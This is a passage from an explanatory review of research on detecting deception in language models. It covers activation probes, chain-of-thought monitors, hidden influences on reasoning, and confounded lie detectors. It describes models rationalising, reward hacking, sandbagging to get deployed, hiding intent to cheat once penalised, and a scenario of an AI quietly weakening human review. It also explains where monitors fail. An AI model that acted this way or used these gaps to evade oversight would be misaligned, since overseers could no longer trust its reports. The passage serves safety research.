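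They also compared probes with a reasoning monitor, GPT-5-nano, on the harder task of predicting whether a model that picked the hinted option would have picked it without the hint. A probe applied to the activations before any reasoning did about as well as the monitor did with the full text. A probe applied to the activations at the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for two of the models and slightly for the third.

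These results and Haralambiev's are compatible. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect rationalisation rather than lying, using labels they got by rerunning each question without the hint. Their method therefore doesn't depend on the model writing something it disbelieves. Rationalisation seems to evade probes trained to detect deception but not, in these tests, probes trained to detect rationalisation. However, a developer can produce such labels only after guessing what might be influencing the model. The probes were nonlinear, the tasks all had explicit hints, and the monitor was small, so the probes' advantage over a stronger monitor reading the same text may be smaller.

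A model that justifies itself may also have no settled belief. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models with narrow extra training gave contradictory answers when asked about themselves repeatedly. In one sample, a model trained on examples of reward hacking said that it aimed to assert its dominance. In another, it denied having any goal beyond answering helpfully and accurately. The paper suggests that the original model's habits of harmlessness mix with the new tendencies and yield pleasant reasons for bad behaviour. However, the study did not examine the activations, and the paper says the denial might be better described as active deception. A simple first test of whether the Fanatic believes its hostility helps the user would be to ask it many times.

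### Reflexes

Smith and colleagues describe three levels of deception, adapted from a 1986 collection on animal deceit edited by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson. At the lowest level, *passive* deception, the misleading signal is part of the deceiver itself. Their example is a stick insect, which fools predators without intending anything.

*Conditioned* deception is an instinct or a learned habit that responds to circumstances. An opossum instinctively plays dead when threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably also an example of conditioned deception.

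In *complex* deception, someone acts because of the effect the act will have on another's mind. A poker player bluffs because of what it will make the opponent think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. An AI system that underperformed on a test because it reasoned that a low score would get it deployed would be deceiving in this way.

A probe that detects strategic deception, such as a poker player's, may not detect simpler kinds, such as a dog's. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that the levels of deception have much in common inside a network, and they expect the lower ones to use separate, special-purpose mechanisms. Success at detecting reflexive deception is equally poor evidence that a probe can detect strategic deception. Researchers have tested probes on models trained to behave badly in response to a trigger phrase, and Smith and colleagues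 ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or merely executing a conditioned response.

Their example of a hard case comes from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025). A model summarises loan applications, and a second copy of it reads each summary and decides on the loan. The synthetic data reward decisions that favour certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any summary that mentions nationality. After reinforcement learning, the summaries describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, and the second copy decides accordingly.

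The model might be planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities without being aware of why. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would require an investigation.

If the bias is a reflex, the model's written reasoning and its activations could both show nothing wrong. Each summary looks like an ordinary, rather severe assessment. The reasoning needn't contain any plan, and a deception probe would correctly find no intent to deceive. A probe for nationality wouldn't settle whether the model uses the applicant's nationality, because a fair model that had read the same application would probably represent it too.

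The bias is still easy to expose. A tester can change the nationality in an otherwise identical application and compare the two summaries, without assuming anything about the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues leave lower-level deception out of their project partly because developers can measure a habit such as flattery in a model's behaviour and reduce it with further training. But this only helps with habits that someone has thought to measure. A monitor that judges one transcript at a time will not make the comparison, and a developer who takes two clean readings as sufficient has no reason to run the test.

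Finding out which level a behaviour belongs to also takes comparisons. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. A similar test for the loan model would change what it is told about the reader of its summaries. If its language stays just as harsh when it is told that the reader already has the nationality, or has no interest in it, the model probably isn't writing to influence that reader's beliefs.

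*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, has a category for such cases called "behavioral deception", which it defines as misleading output that arises from training dynamics, statistical regularities or a model's architecture, rather than from the model pursuing an outcome that deception would help achieve.

Something similar may already occur in realistic training. Haralambiev quotes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found models that misbehaved in some contexts while appearing "truly aligned" in others, with harmless written reasoning. They warned that techniques for drawing out hidden knowledge might fail on such models, because the models may not know they are misaligned. They considered this less worrying than deliberate faking, since the misconduct isn't consistent across situations. Haralambiev suspects that training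 a model to justify its conduct could make the misconduct consistent, but the experiment on weight questions doesn't test this.

### A prompt that changes what the model believes

A false belief can also come from the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. The prompts were plain, saying roughly that the model was a helpful assistant with a certain name and developer. They had hoped to create a clean example of lying, since Gemini would be making false statements about something it presumably knew.

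Instead, Gemini behaved as though it believed them. In more theatrical scenarios, such as one that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, a follow-up telling it to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always brought back the Gemini identity. With the Qwen prompt, bringing it back took either extensive questioning and convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to break a model's safeguards.

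The wording made a large difference. When the prompt told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, the same follow-up easily restored its identity. Gemini also didn't keep identities that were obviously fictional, or implausible ones such as politicians. With an empty system prompt, it was hard to talk Gemini into being Qwen. Smith and colleagues infer that a plausible enough prompt can change what a model believes about itself, so that its statement "I am Qwen" is false but honest.

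Smith and colleagues consider whether Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, and reject this explanation because the prompt to pretend had no such lasting effect. That argument isn't conclusive, because an obedient model would also respond differently to the two prompts. If told to pretend, it would drop the role when the user said to stop, but if told that it is Qwen, it would have no role to drop and would carry on. Smith and colleagues inferred the belief from behaviour alone, so the activations may still have distinguished the assigned identity from the real one.

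Suppose a system prompt wrongly tells a coding agent that it is working on a disposable copy of a customer database. The agent deletes records, explains why this is harmless, and believes what it writes. A lie detector would correctly find no deception, and a reasoning monitor that relies on the same prompt would make the same mistake as the agent. Anyone with access to the facts outside the conversation could easily detect this failure, because checking the agent's permissions would reveal the mistake in seconds.

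### Deception that no single thought represents

In all these cases, somebody could identify the source of the problem, such as a bad argument, a habit or a false premise. Smith and colleagues also describe patterns of behaviour that have no such source. A chess program that works by searching through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice this pattern and prepare for it. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, since the search may find each one anew. Smith and colleagues call such patterns *tacit*. They don't think language models work in quite this way, and use the program only to show that a pattern can be real without a common internal cause that a probe could find.

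Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had applied a related thought to deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). The essay addresses researchers who hoped to train AI systems out of deception by penalising deceptive outputs or deceptive thoughts. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Barring a great success in alignment, deceiving its operators would help an AI system to achieve many of its objectives. This is a fact about the world, and would be true even if the system had never had a deceptive thought.
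2. A generally capable system has general methods for discovering and exploiting useful facts, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form.
3. Training against deception teaches the system to avoid thoughts like the ones that drew a penalty. It can't teach the system to avoid the general methods without crippling it.
4. As the system grows more capable, it combines those methods in ways that never came up in training. Some combinations will bring the benefits of deception without including any step that looks deceptive.
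5. So a system can come to deceive its operators although it has learned to avoid every recognisably deceptive thought.

Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Long lists of instructions cause delays because people stop to review them. The AI has learned not to think about getting around human review, so it treats the delays as an unexplained obstacle, as it would a slow computer. It restates the situation as an abstract planning problem and solves that, without ever considering what the operators will believe. The solution is a timetable that leads the operators to scrutinise the instructions less.

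In the story, deception can also emerge without warning, even though training changes a network in small steps. The habit of restating problems can develop slowly on thousands of harmless tasks and then, once fully formed, produce deception the first time a suitable task arises. Good behaviour in a less capable system would therefore be weak evidence about a more capable one.

Soares describes the story as fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. He claims that any set of tools powerful enough to do the work will have a similar vulnerability, if not this one. Mark Xu, then of the Alignment Research Center, responded to a draft by asking why the nearest way past the AI's trained aversions would be a translation into abstract planning "instead of something far more mundane". Soares called it a fair question. The answer matters for monitoring because a mundane workaround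 would be more likely to look like deception and so be caught. Premise 4 requires the effective combinations to be ones that monitors don't recognise, but the essay supports this with a story rather than an argument about which combinations would come first.

Readers objected to premise 3 as well. One proposed an AI that evaluates whole plans for deceptiveness, restating each plan in several ways before judging it. It would also count any plan to get the results of deception by other means as deceptive. Such an AI might still find a workaround by accident, but it wouldn't be searching for one. That reader anticipated the reply that new ways of framing problems would take the evaluation outside the conditions it had learned to work in. Another reader pointed out that deception is a relation between an AI and a person. An AI that understood this could treat misleading its operators as a bad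 consequence, like any other harm, and use its ordinary planning to avoid it.

The longest exchange concerned an AI that actively wants to be honest. It would then use its intelligence to be honest as much as to pursue its other goals, and might try to find and remove subtle ways its plans could mislead people. A critic replied that "avoid deception" is a much vaguer training target than a concrete engineering goal. The critic thought training would probably produce reflexive aversions, which a more reflective system would come to see as obstacles. The defender agreed that this could happen but saw no reason why it must, because an agent can stably divide its effort between two competing things it values.

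Soares allows for two kinds of solution. Developers could build a system for which deceiving the operators really wouldn't help, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could make sure that its methods never combine in the wrong way, which would take a far deeper understanding of the system than penalising deceptive thoughts does. Soares suggests triggering an alert whenever a new combination sharply raises the system's expected chance of success, and having people review each one.

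If the argument is right, neither activation probes nor written reasoning would reliably reveal the misalignment. A probe that reads one token, or a short stretch of them, would find no deception because none is there. The argument that long chains of dependent steps must pass through text implies that part of the plan would be visible, but each visible step would be innocent. A reasoning monitor would have to work out what the finished plan does to the operators, which the model has not done.

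That is difficult but possible, and a capable reader who knew how the laboratory reviewed its instructions could probably do it for a plan as simple as the one in the story. The essay reports no experiment, so it does not show whether real systems behave like this. One later reviewer counted it among the most important pieces on the alignment problem but thought the idea needed developing with less reliance on stories. As a first experiment, researchers could train a model against recognisable deception on one set of tasks, give it new tasks in which a misleading plan scores best, and judge its plans by what they cause the overseer to believe. If the argument is right, misleading plans will become more common as models become more capable, while probes and readers of the individual steps continue to find nothing.

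## Influences that the written reasoning never mentions

A chain of thought can omit a factor that changed the answer even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a model screens job applications and judges a gap in employment more harshly when the applicant is over fifty. Its reasoning would discuss the gap but not the applicant's age. The model may not be hiding anything, because age only affected how much weight it gave the gap.

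### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers usually study such omissions by planting an influence, so that they know what the reasoning should mention. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint. Some hints cited a professor who favoured a wrong option, and others offered what looked like leaked information. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for keywords tied to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

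| Where the keywords appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor with access only to the answers would find the keywords in a third of these responses, and one with access to both the answers and the chain of thought would find them in 88%. In the remaining 11.8%, the keywords appeared in neither. This share was 2.4% when the hint cited a professor, about 17% when it offered illicit information, and 38% when it was a visual pattern, though only 186 responses followed a visual pattern.

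The 11.8% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Young counted every response that chose the hinted option, and some models would presumably have made the same mistake without the hint and so had nothing to acknowledge. Keywords also miss paraphrases, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable. But the keywords included "sequence" and "source", which a model could easily use in answering a biology question for reasons unrelated to the hint. Even a real mention isn't necessarily an admission of influence, since a model can mention the professor's opinion, reject it and then choose the same option for other stated reasons. In a companion study, Young found that changing only the classifier could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

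Models can often answer questions like these without writing any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the omissions, because the network computes an answer internally and the chain of thought then rationalises it. They also argued that the chain of thought can be monitored when a task is too hard for the model to do without one.

### What the model needs its reasoning for

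Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning is too coarse. A model may need to reason in writing to reach a diagnosis without needing to write anything about the patient's age. They therefore distinguish four levels, based on what the reasoning is necessary for. The levels concern a *monitored property*, meaning whatever the monitor has to predict, such as whether age influenced the diagnosis or whether a coding agent cheated. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, which produces one token.

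| Level | What requires the written reasoning | In a diagnosis | In a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could diagnose the case at once | The task is simple, and so is the cheat, such as hard-coding the test answers |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units first, and can then take age into account in a single pass | The model has to reason to discover that it can't solve the task honestly, but the cheat is still simple |
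| 2 | The monitored property as well | Age slightly biases the reasoning about other matters and can't act separately from it | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at some points, but no step is about cheating |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the property | The model has to reason at length about age | The cheat is so complex that planning it takes m consecutive passes |

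Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. From Level 1 on, the model has no answer before it writes its chain of thought, so the chain of thought can't be a rationalisation of one. But only Level 3.m requires the model to spend a continuous stretch of computation on the property itself.

Bürger and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become monitorable at Level 3.m when m is large enough. They make exceptions for models whose developers have trained the reasoning text directly, models that can control that text well, and models whose reasoning is illegible. Emmons and colleagues found near-perfect monitoring on tasks that required reasoning. Those tasks were very likely at Level 3.m, so the hierarchy would explain why the two groups got different results. Nobody has tested the prediction by varying m.

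Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of dependent steps must pass through text, and this argument also applies most clearly at Level 3.m. It gives some assurance about sabotage that takes hundreds of steps to plan, but much less about a slight bias in judgement, which could operate at Level 1 or 2 however long the reasoning is.

### Measuring an influence that nobody wrote down

Researchers need to know how often an omitted factor affected the answer before they can show that the omission is a failure. Bürger and colleagues compare a prompt that states an attribute, such as the patient's sex, with the same prompt without that statement. They pick a target answer, here the correct diagnosis, and run the model many times on each version. When the model reasons before answering, let p₁₁ be the probability of the target answer with the attribute present, and p₀₁ the probability with it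 absent.

Without the attribute, the model still reaches the target answer at rate p₀₁, from other evidence or by luck. Bürger and colleagues assume that adding the attribute doesn't make such answers more common. Of all the responses to the full prompt, then, at most p₀₁ reach the target without any systematic influence from the attribute. The rest of the target answers, p₁₁ − p₀₁, must owe something to it. Dividing by p₁₁ turns this into a share of the target answers:

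R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁.

If the attribute makes the target answer less likely, R is set at zero. Epidemiologists call this quantity the *excess fraction*. The monitorability score compares it with a, the share of target answers whose chain of thought uses the attribute as a reason:

score = min(1, a / R).

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 600 of 1,000 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 450 of 1,000 when it doesn't. Then R is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60, or 0.25, so sex influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct diagnoses. If the reasoning mentions sex in 30 of the 600, a is 30 / 600, or 0.05, and the score is a / R, or 0.2. The reasoning then mentions sex at most a fifth as often as sex influenced the diagnosis. If it mentions sex in 150 or more of the 600, the score is 1.

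R is a minimum, and the true share can be much higher. For example, a model might rely on a certain blood test every time it sees the result, but still reach the right diagnosis half the time without it. R would then be 0.5, although the test influenced every answer. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. A score near zero means that the reasoning omits even the influence that must have been there, while a score of 1 could come from a model that lists every attribute as important in every response, whether or not it mattered. Bürger and colleagues' method can't penalise this because it never establishes that an attribute did not matter.

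The Level 0 score applies to any prompt, but the Level 1 score also requires that the model be unable to answer without reasoning. To check this, the researchers make the model answer immediately with the attribute present, and require the probability of the target answer, p₁₀, to be below 1%.

### Thyroid diagnoses and the patient's sex

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three hard tasks. In one, the model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, including medication history and hormone levels. In the others, it had to identify one of 48 diseases from an interview with a patient, and use facts such as an athlete's height and country to guess which of 14 Olympic sports the athlete competed in.

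Bürger and colleagues counted an attribute only if it raised the chance of the correct answer by more than 8 percentage points for more than five patients with the same condition. They estimated each probability from 1,000 chains of thought. An attribute with no effect could pass the 8-point threshold up to 14% of the time with 100 chains, but less than 0.02% of the time with 1,000. They then calculated the scores from a second batch of 1,000, because an attribute that passes the threshold partly by luck looks more influential in the first batch than it is, which would have made the reasoning look worse than it was.

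Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each chain of thought used an attribute in its reasoning or only repeated it, because models often begin by restating everything they know about the patient. Its labels matched the researchers' own about 95% of the time. For every failure they reported, the researchers checked ten chains of thought in which the judge had found no influence, and agreed with the judge on all of them.

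On the thyroid task, two attributes scored close to zero even when the model couldn't answer without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. The reasoning also rarely mentioned sex or age on the task with 48 diseases. Three other models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, showed failures too.

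These percentages are averages over only the cases in which the attribute passed the 8-point threshold, so they don't mean that sex influences a fifth of all the model's thyroid diagnoses. The experiment also compared prompts with and without the sentence about sex, rather than male and female patients, so it doesn't show that the model would give a man and a woman with the same test results different diagnoses.

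The scores also don't show where in the reasoning the influence entered. At Level 1, the model might have reasoned through the laboratory values and considered sex only in the last pass before the answer. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the attribute into the prompt and made the model answer from that point, keeping both the words of the reasoning and their activations fixed. If they had fixed only the words, the network would have reprocessed them with the new prompt, and the attribute could have influenced the answer through the recomputed activations.

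For sex, this test produced only about 7% of the effect of including the attribute from the start, and for the thyroxine entry, 14%. If the attribute could have its full influence at the end, the two effects would have been about equal. Most of the influence must therefore have occurred while the model was reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2. The test doesn't show whether the attribute slightly biased many steps or strongly affected one or two.

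Bürger and colleagues list three possible mechanisms:

- The attribute subtly biases the reasoning towards one answer.
- The model uses the attribute implicitly. For example, normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, and the model may apply the right range without saying why.
- The model reasons about the attribute explicitly inside the network but doesn't write this down.

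The second would be good medical practice, and most doctors would do the same. But a monitor asked whether sex affected the diagnosis would still answer incorrectly, and it would do no better with a factor the model should ignore.

The score also depends on an assumption about which influences a chain of thought should mention. No readable text could describe everything the network computes, so Bürger and colleagues require it to mention only the key factors. They assume that an attribute is a key factor if its effect is systematic and not vanishingly small. They concede that this could be false, since an attribute might tip many close decisions without being a key factor in any of them. But for many kinds of oversight the distinction doesn't matter much. If an applicant's age decides the close cases in a hiring system, the employer needs to know about it either way.

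The result refutes the general claim that a model's reasoning can be monitored whenever the model needs it to complete a task. But all the tasks were harmless and the models were small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how often frontier models leave out the influences that developers worry about.

### Whether the activations fill the gap

Bürger and colleagues did not train probes to look for the missing influences, so their experiment shows only that the reasoning monitor fails. As with nationality in the loan summaries, a probe that found the patient's sex in the activations wouldn't show that the model used it, which is what a monitor would have to detect.

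Probes can sometimes detect that a planted hint influenced a model's answer when the written reasoning never mentions the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin, and separately Denamganaï, found this using labels from reruns without the hint. Such labels work well when the hint is strong, because a model that picks an option it would almost never have chosen without the hint has clearly followed it.

With weaker influences, the labels become mostly noise. In the invented example above, the model was correct in 45% of runs without the patient's sex. If a researcher reran each of the 600 correct diagnoses once without it, about 330 would come out wrong, and the researcher would label those as influenced by sex. But if an attribute had no effect, so that the model was right 60% of the time with or without it, about 240 of the 600 would still come out wrong by chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't help,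 because a small change in the prompt can alter one early word and, through it, the rest of the reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that such comparisons can show how often an attribute influenced the answers, but not which answers it influenced. With enough data, a probe might still learn something from noisy labels. But the researchers could not use the same labels to check whether the probe classified any particular response correctly, and a monitor has to classify individual responses.

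Another approach is to look for the part of the network through which the influence acts, which researchers could then monitor directly. Li and colleagues tried this with appeals to authority. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. In one case, the model correctly identified the subject of a speech by Pope Urban II, then changed its answer when the prompt added that a Stanford professor preferred another option. With the statement, the model chose the endorsed option 112 times, including 48 times on questions it had answered correctly without the statement. Presenting the same option as the user's own belief had a weaker effect.

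Li and colleagues gave a monitor, GPT-5.4, the correct answers, and it correctly sorted all 22 cases in a balanced test into those where the expert's opinion had changed the model's answer and those where it hadn't. Checking whether the model's final answer was right would have worked equally well. In a small set of cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but this doesn't establish that they described the expert's influence accurately.

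To find the cause inside the network, Li and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on the question without the expert's opinion, saved some of its activations, and copied them into a run with the opinion. If the copied activations come from the part of the network that carries the expert's influence, the model should move back towards its original answer. They measured this with the margin between the model's scores for the correct option and for the endorsed one:

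share restored = (patched margin − margin with the opinion) / (margin without it − margin with it).

For example, suppose the margin is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching. The patch has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the original preference. Li and colleagues then asked whether patching restored more in cases where the model had changed its answer than in matched cases where it hadn't.

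None of the seven analyses isolated a compact cause. A broad scan for promising sites gave a positive result, but it disappeared when the selected sites were patched or new cases were tested.

Adding the expert's opinion changed the answers, so something in the network must have carried that effect. It may be spread over many parts. Suppose two parts each carry the opinion, and either is enough to change the answer. Patching only one doesn't restore the original answer, because the other still changes it. A researcher who patches one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, although patching both would restore the original answer.

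The measure may also have hidden a real effect. In the example above, the opinion lowered the margin by 6, so a patch that raises it by 0.5 restores about 8%. In a matched case where the opinion lowered the margin only from 4 to 3.5, the same gain of 0.5 restores 100%. The matched cases can therefore score higher even if the patch raises the margin by the same amount in every case. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the denominators, and say that either a distributed mechanism or inadequate methods could explain their results.

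Activations have so far provided less information about appeals to authority than the output has. For the unmentioned influences on diagnoses, activations were most informative in the experiment that held them fixed, which showed that the patient's sex affected the diagnosis during the reasoning rather than at the end. But the researchers had to suspect beforehand that sex had an influence and rerun the model with the patient's sex changed, which a monitor that reads the activations of a single response can't do.

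### How training changes what models write down

Developers can make omissions more common by penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model on coding tasks when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model largely stopped stating such intentions but continued to cheat. They therefore recommend against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought.

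Such training doesn't always do obvious damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, and concluded that this probably hadn't substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* was largely favourable. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

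Reinforcement learning that doesn't target the reasoning text can even improve monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined earlier reports that monitorability rises in the first stages of such training. They found that it does in some cases, but the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but by November it expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two capabilities relevant to monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and *controllability*, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should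 contain.

Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls both capabilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored. A model that doesn't need written reasoning may still write it out by default.

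Still, the first of these capabilities can change a task's place in the hierarchy of necessity, because the levels describe a task for a particular model. If a new model can do without written reasoning what an older one had to write out, a task at Level 1 for the older model drops to Level 0 for the new one. A plan that used to take many passes may take only a few, so behaviour at Level 3.m, where Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work, can drop below that level.

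In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*). It then tracked those foundations in its tests of unreleased frontier models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

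In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models the institute had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning misconduct. If it does, an overseer can no longer assume that a moderately difficult plan will appear in a model's written reasoning.

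The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, the institute says this finding applies only to models given explicit instructions and gives no figures for ordinary use.

The institute's tests and OpenAI's therefore measure how much a model can leave unwritten, rather than how often it omits something that influenced it. Bürger and colleagues did measure how often this happens, but their method takes a lot of computing. The thyroid task alone would have required about 23 million chains of thought without a shortcut that discarded unpromising attributes early. All their experiments together took roughly 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and these demands kept them from testing any model above 31 billion parameters.

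## Probes that track something other than their target

A probe may also miss an influence that the written reasoning leaves out, because it learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. That may be a *confounder*, a property that correlates with the target in those data. If all the deceptive examples are long and all the honest ones are short, a probe that measures length fits the labels as well as one that detects deception. Testing on held-out examples from the same source can't distinguish the two probes, because length and deception coincide there too.

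### When truth and obedience coincide

Suppose a developer wants a probe that detects true answers. The developer tells a model to answer questions correctly, writes either the right answer or a wrong one into the model's reply, and records the activations. In this dataset, an answer is true exactly when it follows the instruction.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, though a real network mixes such properties across thousands. The first number is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 for an obedient answer and −3 for a disobedient one. If all the true answers are obedient and all the false ones disobedient, the true answers are at (1, 3) and the false ones at (−1, −3). The difference-in-means direction is (2, 6), so an activation (x, y) scores 2x + 6y. True answers score 20 and false ones −20, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. But the probe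 relies mostly on obedience, because the second number differs more between the two classes than the first does.

The problem appears once a prompt asks for wrong answers, so that a true answer disobeys and a false one obeys:

| Answer | Activation | Original probe | Probe retrained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, obedient | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| false, disobedient | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
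| true, disobedient | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| false, obedient | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

On the last two kinds of answer, the original probe's AUROC is 0, because every false answer scores above every true one. If the developer adds these answers to the training data with correct labels, the class averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Obedience now averages to zero in each class, so the new direction, (2, 0), depends only on truth.

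Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced the same ambiguity in real models. In a game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

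Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then scored 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the true bit could still be read from the model's activations. The first probe's score alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

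The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and they included labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. When two properties coincide in the training labels, the labels don't determine which one a probe picks up. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

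### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

The training data for published lie detectors contain coincidences of this kind too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested what those detectors track by having language models play 15 characters who hold false beliefs. Five exist in real life, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, including a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician.

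Each model answered roughly 100 yes-or-no questions per persona, once as the persona and once as the ordinary assistant. The system prompt could describe the character but not tell the model what to answer. "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B assert that the government had faked the Moon landing. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly incorrectly as the persona. This filter and a manual review left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

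They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This is broader than the usual meaning of "lie", since a persona may be sincere. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user whatever led the model to give it.

In the first test, eight earlier probes and a version of one adapted to chat conversations scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Most of the probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. These results prove little, because every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe that recognised only the prompt would have reached an AUROC of 1.

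A stricter test puts the same persona prompt before both answers. The prompt describes the model as a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the reply is either the conspiracy theorist's answer or the one the model gave as the assistant. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, and for a separate test in which truth conflicts with obeying instructions.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
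|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, different method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
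| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe that relies on the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Under the persona prompt, it rated a false answer as more honest than a true one in about two thirds of pairs. The scores of two other probes barely changed, so sharing a prompt doesn't make every earlier method fail.

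Inserting a reply into a conversation that would not normally have produced it might itself distort a probe's scores. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the assistant prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, and the supervised probe that had fallen from 0.862 to 0.438 scored 0.819. Inserted text alone therefore can't explain the earlier drops in score.

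### Three confounders and a repair

The persona prompt changes several things at once. A true answer now disobeys the prompt, is less likely as a continuation, and contradicts what the character believes. von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these:

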